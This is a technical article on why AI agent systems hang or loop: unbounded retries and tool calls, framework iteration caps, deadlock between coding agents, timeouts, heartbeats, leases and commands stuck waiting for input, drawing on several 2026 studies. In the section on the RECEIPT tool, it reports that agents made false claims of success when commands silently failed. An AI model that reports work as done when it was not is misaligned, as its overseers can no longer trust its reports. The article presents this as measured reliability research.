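```
loop        continues if finish_reason is missing or "tool_calls"
            (depends on model or tool output)
model call  costly
append      adds to messages
exit        finish_reason changes
            (depends on model output)
bound       none
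```

It supplements them with models of eight frameworks. These models cover behaviour that the code doesn't spell out, such as a framework calling a tool that the developer registered in another file. They also link each configured cap to the part of the program it limits.

From these facts, the tool builds a *dependence graph*. Its nodes represent loops, model calls, growing data and similar elements, and its edges show how execution can move between them. The tool then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where every node can be reached from every other, so execution can circle indefinitely. It ignores exits and bounds at this stage because it is checking only whether repetition can occur, not how it might stop.

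IAL-Scan keeps a cycle as a candidate if an agent can reach it and it repeats agent actions, costs money or accumulates data. It discards familiar harmless patterns, such as fetching successive pages of a list or running tests. It then determines whether each remaining cycle is controlled by something deterministic, such as a counter, or something nondeterministic, such as model output, tool results, errors or the state of an outside service.

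The *bound coverage* check tests whether a limit applies to the repeated path itself. A framework's default limit counts if it covers the path. A limit that is merely near the path does not count, and neither does one that the developer has disabled or that execution can bypass.

Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5 by default) reviews each ambiguous candidate using a short extract of the code. It can only suggest removing a candidate, for instance because it found a firm limit. IAL-Scan accepts the suggestion only if the extract supports it and the earlier analysis does not contradict it.

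### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues collected Python projects from GitHub that used one of the eight frameworks and had at least one star, excluding tutorials and the frameworks themselves. IAL-Scan found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each finding, settled a few disagreements, and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six were real feedback paths, but they had limits that were hard to see, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

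| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

In one of the retry failures, a project called LiteRAG keeps asking a model for a plan until the program can parse the response. The code discards parsing errors instead of showing them to the developer or passing them to the model. The program also repeats the same model call if it rejects a plan that it could parse.

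The researchers also switched off parts of the tool one at a time and ran the complete version three times. They did this on the 264 projects with candidates. The right-hand column gives how many of the 68 confirmed failures each version reported:

| Version of IAL-Scan | Findings | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, run 1 | 74 | 68 |
| Complete, run 2 | 73 | 64 |
| Complete, run 3 | 70 | 60 |
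| Without the bound coverage check | 70 | 60 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 103 | 62 |
| Without the check for agent activity | 87 | 62 |
| Without framework models | 276 | 61 |
| Without review by a language model | 340 | 68 |

The candidates were identical in all three complete runs, so the variation comes from the language model's review. Hou and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the bound coverage check improves both precision and recall, because the version without it scored the same as the third complete run. The language model may recognise many of the limits by itself. The framework models make a much clearer difference. Without them, the tool reported almost four times as many findings but no more real failures.

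The choice of reviewing model matters too. GPT-5.4-mini kept 136 of the 340 candidates, yet these included only 41 of the 68 failures.

For comparison, the researchers gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex three minutes per project to look for such loops. It reported 140 findings, which included 50 of the 68 failures, but it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. GPT-5.5, prompted with one file at a time, found 23 of the 68. IAL-Scan scores 68 out of 68 because the list contains only failures that it found.

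The researchers also reviewed 239 places that these two alternatives had flagged but IAL-Scan had not, and found 7 more failures. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known failures, or 91%. The true share is probably lower, since nobody looked for missed failures in the other 6,285 projects.

The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample. This is probably an underestimate of how often developers of public projects forget a limit, and it is not an estimate of how often agents hang. IAL-Scan reads code without running it, so it finds loops that could happen, and the models in those projects may nearly always stop on their own. But the study also deliberately excludes loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the agent's actions. An agent that keeps rewording the same fruitless search counts as safe if a cap covers it, even if the cap allows thousands of steps.

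### The caps that frameworks provide

Most frameworks have a default cap, but the defaults differ by a factor of a thousand. The table summarises LangChain's guide to LangGraph, OpenAI's *Running agents*, CrewAI's *Agents* and LangChain's reference pages on *max_iterations*, *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* and tool limits.

| Framework and cap | Default | When a run reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, super-steps | 10,007 | Raises an error |
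| OpenAI Agents SDK, turns | 10 | Raises an error, or returns a fallback answer if the developer supplies one |
| CrewAI, iterations | 20 | The agent must give its best answer |
| LangChain's classic agent, steps | 15 | Returns a fixed message that the agent stopped |
| LangChain, optional limit on model calls | None | Ends the run or raises an error |
| LangChain, optional limit on tool calls | None | Blocks the tool and lets the run continue |

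LangGraph's default limit has been 10,007 super-steps from version 1.1.4 through LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24*, released on 20 November 2026. This is so high that it hardly protects against waste. An agent that alternates between a model node and a tool node uses two super-steps per turn, so it can take about 5,000 turns. At ten seconds per super-step, it would run for almost 28 hours before reaching the limit. Developers may not expect this, since Machine Learning Plus's tutorial still gives the default as 25.

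Of the findings of Hou and colleagues, 23 are in LangGraph projects, so this default may limit some of those loops. A loop written inside one node isn't subject to the cap, but a cycle through the graph's own edges would eventually reach it. The study doesn't say how many of the 23 are of each kind.

CrewAI's documentation is inconsistent about the default iteration cap, which another page gives as 25. The framework sets no time limit unless the developer adds one. It also has an optional planning phase in which, by default, the agent keeps revising its plan until it is ready, so the model determines when the phase ends. The documentation does not make clear whether the iteration cap applies to this phase.

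Developers can remove some limits. Since version 0.16.0, OpenAI's Agents SDK has let them turn off the turn limit by setting it to `None`. LangChain's classic agent accepts the same value, with a warning that it could cause an infinite loop.

The program's behavior at the cap matters as much as the number. LangChain's classic agent returns the sentence "Agent stopped due to max iterations" in place of an answer, so a program that only checks for text will treat it as a result. The optional tool limit blocks further calls by default but lets execution continue, according to a copy of the source code on Supermodel Tools' *ToolCallLimitMiddleware* page. The model can then keep issuing calls to the blocked tool until another limit ends the run.

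An error makes the failure obvious, but it can also discard finished work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer posting as nirgi wanted to stop an agent before it reached LangGraph's cap, because the error seemed to prevent the program from returning the partial response. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's framework likewise reports that some of the work seemed complete but that they could not retrieve the last tool result. OpenAI's fallback option avoids the error but does not by itself recover the work. In OpenAI's example, it returns a sentence telling the user that the agent could not finish within the turn limit. OpenAI's JavaScript guide describes errors that can include the state of the run, from which a developer could recover some of the work.

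A spending limit at the model provider can stop loops that every cap in the program misses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company introduced hard monthly limits for organisations and projects on 22 July 2026. Once spending reaches the limit, OpenAI's servers reject further requests with an error. The limit applies to every call to the company's models, including calls from a loop inside a node or around a capped agent. However, it also stops every other agent on the same project, and it does not cover tools or models from other companies.

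## Agents that wait for each other

Two agents that are each waiting for a file the other holds make no model calls and take no steps, so limits on spending, model calls or steps never stop them. Designers of operating systems faced this problem in the 1960s, when computers began to run several programs at once, and most of their remedies also work for agents.

### The four conditions for deadlock

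Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. All four hold in the earlier example of two coding agents that have each locked a file the other needs:

- *Mutual exclusion*: only one agent at a time can hold the lock on a file.
- *Wait for* (now usually called "hold and wait"): A keeps `schema.sql` locked while it waits for `api.py`, and B does the reverse.
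- *No preemption*: the harness does not take a lock away from an agent that is still using it.
- *Circular wait*: A waits for B, and B waits for A.

Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock. Mutual exclusion usually has to stay, because two agents can't safely share a file that one of them is changing. For the other three, Coffman and colleagues describe remedies that they credit to an earlier paper by Havender.

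The first remedy is to request every resource at the start and wait until all of them are free. This can leave resources locked but unused for a long time, and a coding agent often learns which files it needs only halfway through the task. The second is to release every held resource whenever a request fails. This suits resources whose state is easy to save and restore. A coding agent can save an unfinished edit on a separate branch, but another agent may change the file before the first agent gets the lock back. The third is to have every agent lock resources in the same fixed order, which prevents a circle of agents waiting for each other.

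### The wait-for graph

A *wait-for graph* has a node for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. The example has two arrows:

```
A waits for api.py, which B holds       A → B
B waits for schema.sql, which A holds   B → A   (cycle)
```

Whenever an agent starts to wait for a file, the harness looks up which agent holds it, then which agent that one is waiting for, and so on. If the chain leads back to the first agent, the team is deadlocked. This check finds circles of any length and, unlike loop detection, doesn't require judging whether an agent is making progress.

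A cycle proves a deadlock only if the first three conditions hold and there is one copy of each resource. Suppose a team shares one database and two identical test servers. Agent A holds a server and waits for the database, B holds the database and waits for a server, and C is working on the second server. A and B form a cycle but are not deadlocked, because B can use C's server when C finishes.

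For such cases, Coffman and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for a task whose requests the free resources can meet. It assumes that this task finishes and returns everything it holds, then looks for the next one. Any tasks left at the end are deadlocked. In the example it clears C, then B, then A, so there is no deadlock.

Once the harness has found a deadlock, it can end one of the runs to free its locks. Coffman and colleagues also describe a method that assigns a penalty to taking each resource away and searches for the way to break the deadlock with the lowest total penalty. For coding agents, the penalty could be the amount of unfinished work lost.

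### A fixed order of locking

Now suppose both agents must lock files in alphabetical order:

```
1  agent A locks api.py
2  agent B requests api.py             → waits, holding nothing
3  agent A locks schema.sql
4  agent A finishes and releases both  → B can start
```

B still has to wait, but A doesn't need anything from B. The rule works for any number of agents. If agents were waiting in a circle, each would need a file held by the next, and that file would come later in the alphabet than any file the waiting agent held. The names would get later with each step around the circle and still return to the first one, which is impossible.

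An agent that holds `schema.sql` and then finds it also needs `api.py` must release `schema.sql`, lock both files in the right order and read `schema.sql` again. The harness can enforce this by refusing any request that breaks the order. The alternative is to put the rule in the prompt and rely on the agents to follow it.

### Language models as dining philosophers

The *dining philosophers* problem, which Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965, is a standard example of deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right, no forks are left and each waits for a neighbour to put one down.

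In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), language models play the dining philosophers. At each step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. It sees only its own state and whether the two adjacent forks are free. After a meal, the program returns both forks and the philosopher is immediately hungry again. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. In simultaneous play, all philosophers choose at once, while in sequential play they take turns and can see the effects of earlier moves.

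The table shows how often five philosophers deadlocked without exchanging messages, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Player | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
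| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Random actions | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

In one simultaneous episode of the dining philosophers problem with three copies of GPT-5.2, every philosopher took its right fork first, and two of them explained that they were following "a consistent order". The classical solution prevents deadlock by ordering the forks themselves, so that every philosopher takes the lower-numbered of its two forks first. Taking the right fork first doesn't follow a single order of the forks, so each philosopher can end up holding one fork while waiting for a neighbour to release the other.

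Random players deadlocked less often than any of the models in simultaneous play. The difference from GPT-5.2 could be chance, but the other four models deadlocked clearly more often. Random players seldom all reach for the same side, so they avoid the deadlock without any reasoning. But they were poor at sharing, averaging about 1.4 meals per episode between them in sequential play, compared with 3.5 for GPT-5.2.

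The benchmark's definition of deadlock is also broader than that of Coffman and colleagues, in which deadlocked tasks can only wait. A philosopher can always put its fork down, but the benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every philosopher holds one fork, so it doesn't test whether a model would have put its fork down.

Some episodes counted as deadlocks only ran out of steps, which helps to explain Claude's high rate in sequential play. Claude waited in about 36% of its actions in deadlocked episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini in episodes without deadlock. The Claude episodes that reached the step limit were almost all waiting and failed attempts to take a fork. Meals per step were several times lower in sequential than in simultaneous play, which suggests that only one philosopher moves per step. If so, each of the five philosophers gets only six turns, and some of these groups may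 have been slow rather than deadlocked.

### Protocol or capability?

The first version of the *DPBench* paper, which covered three models, concluded that language models struggle to coordinate when they act simultaneously. The later version, with five models, attributes the failure to the protocol, meaning the rules and instructions under which the models play, and not to a lack of capability. The main evidence comes from experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in simultaneous play:

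| Change | Episodes | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 20 | 100.0% (83.9–100.0) |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) |
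| Prompt to wait sometimes before acting | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Prompt with a fixed order for taking forks | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) |

With a single round of messages, Gemini hardly improved and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%. In the first version of the paper, Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that a message reaches the neighbours one step late, after the sender has already acted. The models also often didn't do what they had announced. Three rounds of discussion before each action solved the problem for Gemini but required four to five times as many model calls.

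The fixed-order prompt tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, which leaves at least one philosopher with no fork and prevents a circular wait. All 20 episodes had the same throughput, 22 meals in 30 steps. The model evidently followed the rule the same way each time, so the 20 episodes provide little more information than one would.

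The prediction prompt suggests waiting if everyone is likely to grab a fork at once, which is most of a solution, although Hasan and BusiReddyGari describe the prompt as giving no coordination rule. The prompt's success therefore doesn't show that thinking about the neighbours is enough.

In the dining philosophers problem, a larger group is less likely to deadlock because a deadlock has to include everyone at the table. If each philosopher randomly chooses whether to pick up the left or right fork first, the chance that all choose the same side is 1 in 16 for five philosophers and 1 in 512 for ten. This doesn't apply to a software project, where any two agents can deadlock over two files. Five agents form 10 pairs and ten agents form 45, so a larger team has more opportunities for deadlock.

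These results show that a good protocol can prevent this deadlock if the model follows it. Capability may still matter, since a model must be able to follow the rule for 30 steps. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The experiments with prompts and with several rounds of messages cover only Gemini, so it isn't clear how much either change would help a model that fails for another reason, such as Claude's tendency to wait.

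### Locks in real coding teams

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tried to coordinate its agents through a shared file protected by a lock. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) reports that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it. Some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents together worked only as fast as two or three.

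The lock problems Lin describes involve only one lock, so they cannot include a circular wait between agents. If an agent crashes while holding the lock, the others wait for it but it waits for no one, so the wait-for graph has no cycle. An agent that waits for a lock it already holds forms a cycle only with itself.

In a second account, *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), Lin adds that more prompting didn't help. In *DPBench*, however, one paragraph of prompting was enough. A philosopher there chooses between four actions, and the program returns its forks after each meal. Cursor's agents had to release a lock themselves during much longer work.

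Cursor then tried *optimistic concurrency control*, in which agents read freely but a write fails if the data has changed since they read it. Agents no longer waited for locks, but they kept to small, safe changes and worked for long periods without making progress. In the final design, planner agents assign tasks to workers, which each have their own copy of the code and don't communicate with each other.

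*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a simpler form of locking, used with 16 agents. An agent claims a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed that task, the first agent picks a different one. As long as each agent claims one task at a time and never waits for another task, the second of the four conditions isn't met, so the agents can't deadlock over tasks.

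Dividing the work in advance also worked better in a controlled comparison. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks and either assigned the subtasks or let the agents claim them. With assigned subtasks, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents claimed their own, it was 0.88 times as fast, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

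Fixed assignments make a team more dependent on its slowest member, because no other agent can take over that agent's work. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how far the slowest agent lagged behind the average in each round, and found a median lag of 2.6 seconds with assigned subtasks and 1.4 seconds without. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes a compromise in which the team revises a shared plan as it works. These teams averaged 39.2 seconds per assigned subtask, compared with 75.6 seconds for fixed teams.

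### Livelock and circular delegation

Carlini's locks did not help when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. This is close to a livelock, since the agents were all busy but probably got no further than a single agent would have. Carlini solved it by having an existing compiler, GCC, compile most of the kernel's files. Each agent tested its own compiler on a different random selection of the remaining files and so found different bugs.

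Cursor had a similar problem when it required every commit to be error-free. One small mistake could hold up the whole system, and Lin reports that many agents then got in each other's way trying to fix it. Cursor chose to accept a small, steady rate of errors and fix them before release.

A wait-for graph can't reveal a livelock of this kind because no agent is waiting, which leaves the graph without arrows. Some remedies for deadlock can cause a livelock. If A and B both release their files when a request fails and then try again at the same moment, they can repeat this forever. Waiting a random time before each new attempt usually breaks the pattern.

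Circular delegation can also escape the detector. Suppose each agent below hands on the task and waits for the answer, and each request starts a new copy of the agent with an empty history:

```
1  planner 1 asks coder 1 to fix the login test
2  coder 1 asks reviewer 1 what to change
3  reviewer 1 asks planner 2 for a plan
4  planner 2 asks coder 2 to fix the login test
```

The graph of which agent is waiting for which is a chain that keeps growing but never forms a cycle, and the last agent in it is always active. A cap on each agent's turns doesn't stop the growth, because every new copy starts its own count.

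Treating all planners as one node would reveal the cycle, but it would also flag legitimate delegation. In Cursor's final design, for example, planners pass smaller parts of the job to sub-planners. A more reliable solution is to send a number with the task and reduce it by one at each handover. An agent that receives zero must do the work itself or report failure.

Conversations between agents also need a limit, and Hou and colleagues found many programs without one. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher got two agents that were not the researcher's own to relay each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is under 7,000 tokens a day, which a spending alarm would probably have missed. The researchers were deliberately trying to cause a loop, so the case doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

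Detecting such failures requires measuring the whole team's progress. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted *idle rounds*, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but completed no task, and found more of them in teams that divided the work themselves. An idle round isn't always wasted, because agents sometimes need to talk before they act. In *DPBench*, three rounds of talk prevented the deadlock.

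## Waiting for an answer that may never come

The wait-for graph works because the harness has a record of which agent holds which file, but it has no such record for a payment service on someone else's computer. If the service has been silent for ten minutes, there is no way to tell from the silence whether it has crashed or is about to reply. Waiting longer is pointless if it has crashed, while giving up throws away the answer if it is only slow.

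### Slow or dead

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no protocol can guarantee that several processes will agree on one value if even one of them may stop without notice and the others can't detect that it has stopped. Reaching such an agreement is called *consensus*, and one example is deciding whether to commit or cancel a database transaction. The proof assumes that the network delivers every message exactly once but may take arbitrarily long, and that the processes have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use timeouts.

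In the proof, a state is *bivalent* if both decisions are still possible from it. At least one starting state must be bivalent. Otherwise, there would be two starting states that differ only in one process's input, one always leading to 0 and the other always to 1. If that process stopped immediately, the two states would be identical for the remaining processes, which would then reach the same decision from both, a contradiction.

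The other half of the proof shows that the system can stay bivalent. Whichever message is due next, there is an order of events in which it arrives and both decisions are still possible. Repeating this produces a run in which every message arrives and every process keeps working, but no process ever decides. The protocol hangs because it has to allow for a failure that it could not distinguish from a delay.

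The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that such runs are common. Fischer and colleagues point out that realistic assumptions about timing can make the problem solvable. An agent waiting for one tool isn't trying to reach consensus, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the agent faces the same underlying difficulty. Its harness can use a clock to decide when to stop waiting, but without a firm upper limit on how long a healthy reply can take, it can't tell whether the other side is slow or dead.

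### Detectors that make mistakes

In 1996, Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, proposed giving each process a *failure detector* that is allowed to be wrong. The detector keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed, and it can remove a process from the list later. Two properties describe its quality:

- *Completeness* means that every crashed process eventually stays on the list.
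- *Accuracy* limits false suspicions. In its strictest form, no process appears on the list before it crashes.

A useful failure detector needs both completeness and some accuracy, since a detector can be complete by always suspecting every process, or accurate by never suspecting any. Chandra and Toueg show that the detector can be far from perfect and still allow consensus. If most processes keep working, it is enough that crashed processes are eventually suspected and that, from some point on, at least one working process is no longer suspected by the others.

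They also outline a practical design in which each process q regularly sends a "q-is-alive" message. If process p doesn't receive one before its timeout, it adds q to its list. If a message from q arrives later, p removes q from the list and lengthens its timeout for q. If message delays have no limit, p could keep listing q by mistake forever, but in many real systems the timeout eventually becomes long enough to avoid this.

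A false suspicion does little harm if the system can take it back. Chandra and Toueg's algorithms may stop making progress when the detector is bad enough, which is a loss of liveness, but they stay safe because they never produce conflicting decisions. Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, a system that made false suspicions true by forcing the suspected process to crash. A harness does the same when it kills a command that is slow but still working.

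### What a timeout costs

A timeout on a single tool call is the simplest failure detector. A short timeout cuts off some healthy calls, while a long one lets a dead call hold up the run. Suppose 0.1% of healthy calls take longer than the timeout. If a run makes 200 independent healthy calls, the chance of at least one false timeout is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The next table shows the trade-off for an imaginary tool whose healthy calls take 10 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which long calls become rare quickly:

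| Timeout | Healthy calls cut off | Runs of 200 calls with a false timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 5.0% | nearly 100% |
| 60 s | 0.25% | 39% |
| 69 s | 0.10% | 18% |
| 90 s | 0.012% | 2.4% |
| 120 s | 0.0006% | 0.1% |

Two minutes is a good timeout for this tool because it almost eliminates false alarms and wastes only two minutes per dead call. Choosing a timeout for a shell tool is harder, because one call may list a folder in a few milliseconds and the next may run tests for 40 minutes. If the share of calls longer than t fell only in proportion to 1/t, reducing the share of runs with a false timeout from 18% to 1% would require a timeout 20 times as long. Slow calls also tend to cluster, because an overloaded service delays everything. For the same average rate of false timeouts, clustering means that fewer runs are affected, but each of those has several.

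Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, tested how eight harnesses run shell commands on Linux. The limits differ widely:

| Harness | Limit on a command | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 10 s | Control returns to the model |
| mini-SWE-agent | 30 s | The harness kills the command |
| Claude Code | 120 s | The command moves to the background |
| OpenCode | 120 s | The harness terminates the command |
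| Gemini CLI | 300 s of inactivity | The harness terminates the command |
| Goose, Aider, Terminus 2 | None | The wait continues |

A ten-second limit would be far too short for slow builds if the harness killed the command when time ran out, but it is reasonable if the harness only stops waiting and lets the command keep running. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar "soft timeout" of ten seconds, after which the agent can continue or interrupt the command. A command wrongly suspected of hanging can therefore still finish. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a shell tool that lets the model choose each command's timeout. The model can allow more time for running a test suite than for listing a folder, but it has to predict how long commands take.

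### Watchdogs, heartbeats and leases

Engineers built *watchdog timers* for machines that nobody can reach to restart, such as space probes. A watchdog works as follows:

1. A timer counts down from, say, 60 seconds.
2. The program resets the timer regularly while it is healthy.
3. If the program hangs, the resets stop and the timer reaches zero.
4. The watchdog restarts the program, or first saves a record of what it was doing.

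Saving the record can hang too, so some designs start a second timer that forces the restart. The watchdog has to run outside the program it monitors, because a timer inside a frozen program may freeze with it.

A *heartbeat* applies the same idea across a network. The worker sends a short message at regular intervals, and the receiver runs the timer. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a limit of 35 seconds, two messages in a row can go missing without causing an alarm.

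A *lease* is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. It would have helped with the agents at Cursor that crashed while holding a lock. In this example, each new lease also has a higher number than the last:

```
10:00  agent A gets lease 7 on schema.sql, valid until 10:05
10:04  agent A renews lease 7 until 10:09
10:06  agent A freezes
10:09  lease 7 expires
10:10  agent B gets lease 8
10:12  agent A resumes and tries to save under lease 7 → refused
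```

Agent A froze while it still held the file, so without the number it could overwrite agent B's work at 10:12. The storage system prevents this by rejecting any save with a number lower than the highest it has received. This rule is safe whether agent A was slow or dead, so nobody has to find out which. Agent A loses any unsaved work that depended on the lease, so a lease that is too short has the same drawback as a short timeout.

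### Alive but not advancing

A harness can easily send heartbeats from a timer of its own. Here it does so while the agent waits for a large program to compile:

```
time   heartbeat  files compiled  last change
10:00  alive      312 of 900      10:00
10:05  alive      340 of 900      10:05
10:10  alive      340 of 900      10:05
10:15  alive      340 of 900      10:05
```

The heartbeat shows that the harness is running and that its messages get through. It would continue unchanged even if the compiler had died at 10:05. A watchdog that resets on these heartbeats will therefore not intervene, however long the task is stalled.

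A useful progress signal needs a measure of finished work, taken from the work itself, and the time that measure last changed. It should also include what the agent is waiting for and when the next change is due. Without a due time, the observer can't tell whether the ten-minute gap above is a problem, because it would be normal for an enormous file but alarming for a small one.

Tool calls are a poor measure of progress, because a looping agent keeps making them and would keep resetting the watchdog. Counting compiled files or processed invoices is better, as long as each item counts only once. An open-ended task, like the market analysis described earlier, may have no reliable measure. The harness can then check for milestones, such as a completed chapter, but it still needs a time limit in case the agent doesn't reach one.

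### Commands that wait for a person

Many shell commands ask a question before they act. In an agent's run, there may be nobody to answer. Yang and colleagues collected 158 such commands and ran them in up to three ways: with the input closed, so that the program finds nothing to read; with an open pipe to which nobody writes; and at a terminal where nobody types. The table counts the outcomes:

| Outcome | Closed input | Open pipe | Terminal |
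|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Fails with an error | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Reports success without doing the task | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acts without the usual confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completes normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |

Closing the input prevents most hangs, and seven of the eight harnesses do this when no terminal is attached. But it turns some hangs into safety failures, which are worse and harder to notice than a command that never returns. For example, `docker system prune`, which is supposed to delete unused data, deletes nothing and reports success, and `ssh-keygen` creates a key with an empty passphrase.

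Such waits are uncommon in public records. Across 89,047 agent runs, Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls that waited for input. A quarter of them were waiting for an answer to one question, which Corepack, a helper for JavaScript package managers, asks before downloading the package manager pnpm. In 15 pairs of test tasks, though, an unanswered question at a plain terminal multiplied token use by 2.9.

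A harness could try to answer the questions in advance. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that automatically answers "yes" to a few known installers. This doesn't extend well to unfamiliar programs, since the best predictor Yang and colleagues tested was poor at identifying which commands would wait for an answer. The harness also kills any command that has produced no output for 60 seconds. This stops a command that is waiting for an answer, but it also stops a program that needs to calculate silently for two minutes.

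RECEIPT, the tool that Yang and colleagues built, examines the process instead of its output. Ten times a second, it reads from the operating system what each part of the program is waiting for. It reports a wait for input if three things hold for one second:

- The program is trying to read from an input that the harness controls, and isn't also waiting for a network connection or another program.
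- It produces no output.
- It uses almost no processor time.

The tool detected 85% of the tested waits without a false alarm, giving up some completeness for accuracy. Across five models, false claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9, and token use was 24.4% lower than with a plain terminal. The tool can detect these waits because the command runs on the same machine. A harness waiting for a remote service is in much the same position as the processes that Fischer and colleagues studied, which could observe each other only through messages.

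### Jobs, connections and approvals

Moving a slow command to the background lets the agent continue, but someone still has to notice when it ends. Yang and colleagues examined 52,953 shell calls by the coding agents of six developers at one company. The harness stopped only 81 calls at a time limit. At least 27 of these were loops that the agent wrote to wait for a build, a test pipeline or the output of a background task. The agents also ran 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive.

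Background jobs can also disappear. In one test, a subagent in Claude Code (a helper agent that the main agent starts) launched a background job that ended when the subagent returned, and the agent was not notified. The same job survived when the subagent started it with `nohup`, which makes a process ignore the signal it normally gets when its terminal closes. If the main agent waits only for the lost job's output file, it will stall. A waiting loop should therefore stop when the file appears, the process is gone or a deadline passes.

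Lost connections cause a similar problem inside a model call. Providers often stream a response in pieces over one connection. If the connection breaks without a closing signal, the harness may keep waiting indefinitely. A limit on the total response time would also cut off long answers that are still arriving. A limit on the gap between pieces works better, because each piece resets it. It can still cut off reasoning models, which may send nothing for minutes before they start to answer. Some servers send empty messages (heartbeats) to keep the connection open, but these don't prove that the model is still producing an answer.

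A request for approval can wait even longer. The harness pauses, shows a button in a window nobody has open, and still reports that it is healthy. To prevent this, the request needs a named recipient, a deadline and a default for when nobody replies. Refusing the action is usually the safer default, since automatic approval could have the same effect as the empty passphrase. The agent should then report the refusal or move on to work that doesn't need approval.

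### Subagents and late results

A main agent that delegates work can wait for all its subagents or continue while they run. Waiting is simple, but one subagent that never returns will hold up everything. Continuing avoids that, but results may arrive after the main agent has changed its plan. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents handle such late results.

The benchmark has 200 tasks in eight scenarios, including outdated reports, duplicate reports, failed subagents and *stragglers*, which are important results that arrive late. A controller holds each result until the main agent has reached a suitable point in its work. For example, it may release an old price offer only after the agent has saved a newer agreement. If the agent never reaches that point, the controller releases the result after a maximum waiting time so that the benchmark doesn't hang.

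Each response's score is the average of a process score and an outcome score. The process score measures whether the agent made the necessary changes, kept valid work, avoided forbidden changes and checked the result. In one run, the agent added new requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals but didn't check the revision. No changes were forbidden in this task, so only three process requirements applied, and the agent met two. The outcome was fully correct, so the score was 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2, or 83.3.

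The nine agents' average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. For three of the agents, Zeng and colleagues also ran reference solutions written for each event. These scored 96 to 99, so impossible requirements don't explain the low scores. The nine agents did not include newer and stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Agents did best with stragglers, averaging 60.7, and worst with duplicate reports, averaging 8.6. If a main agent gives up on a slow subagent and starts a replacement, both may eventually deliver the same work, so a false timeout can create the situation these agents handle worst. However, the averages include zeros for runs that ended before the duplicate arrived, so the low score overstates how often agents received a duplicate and mishandled it.

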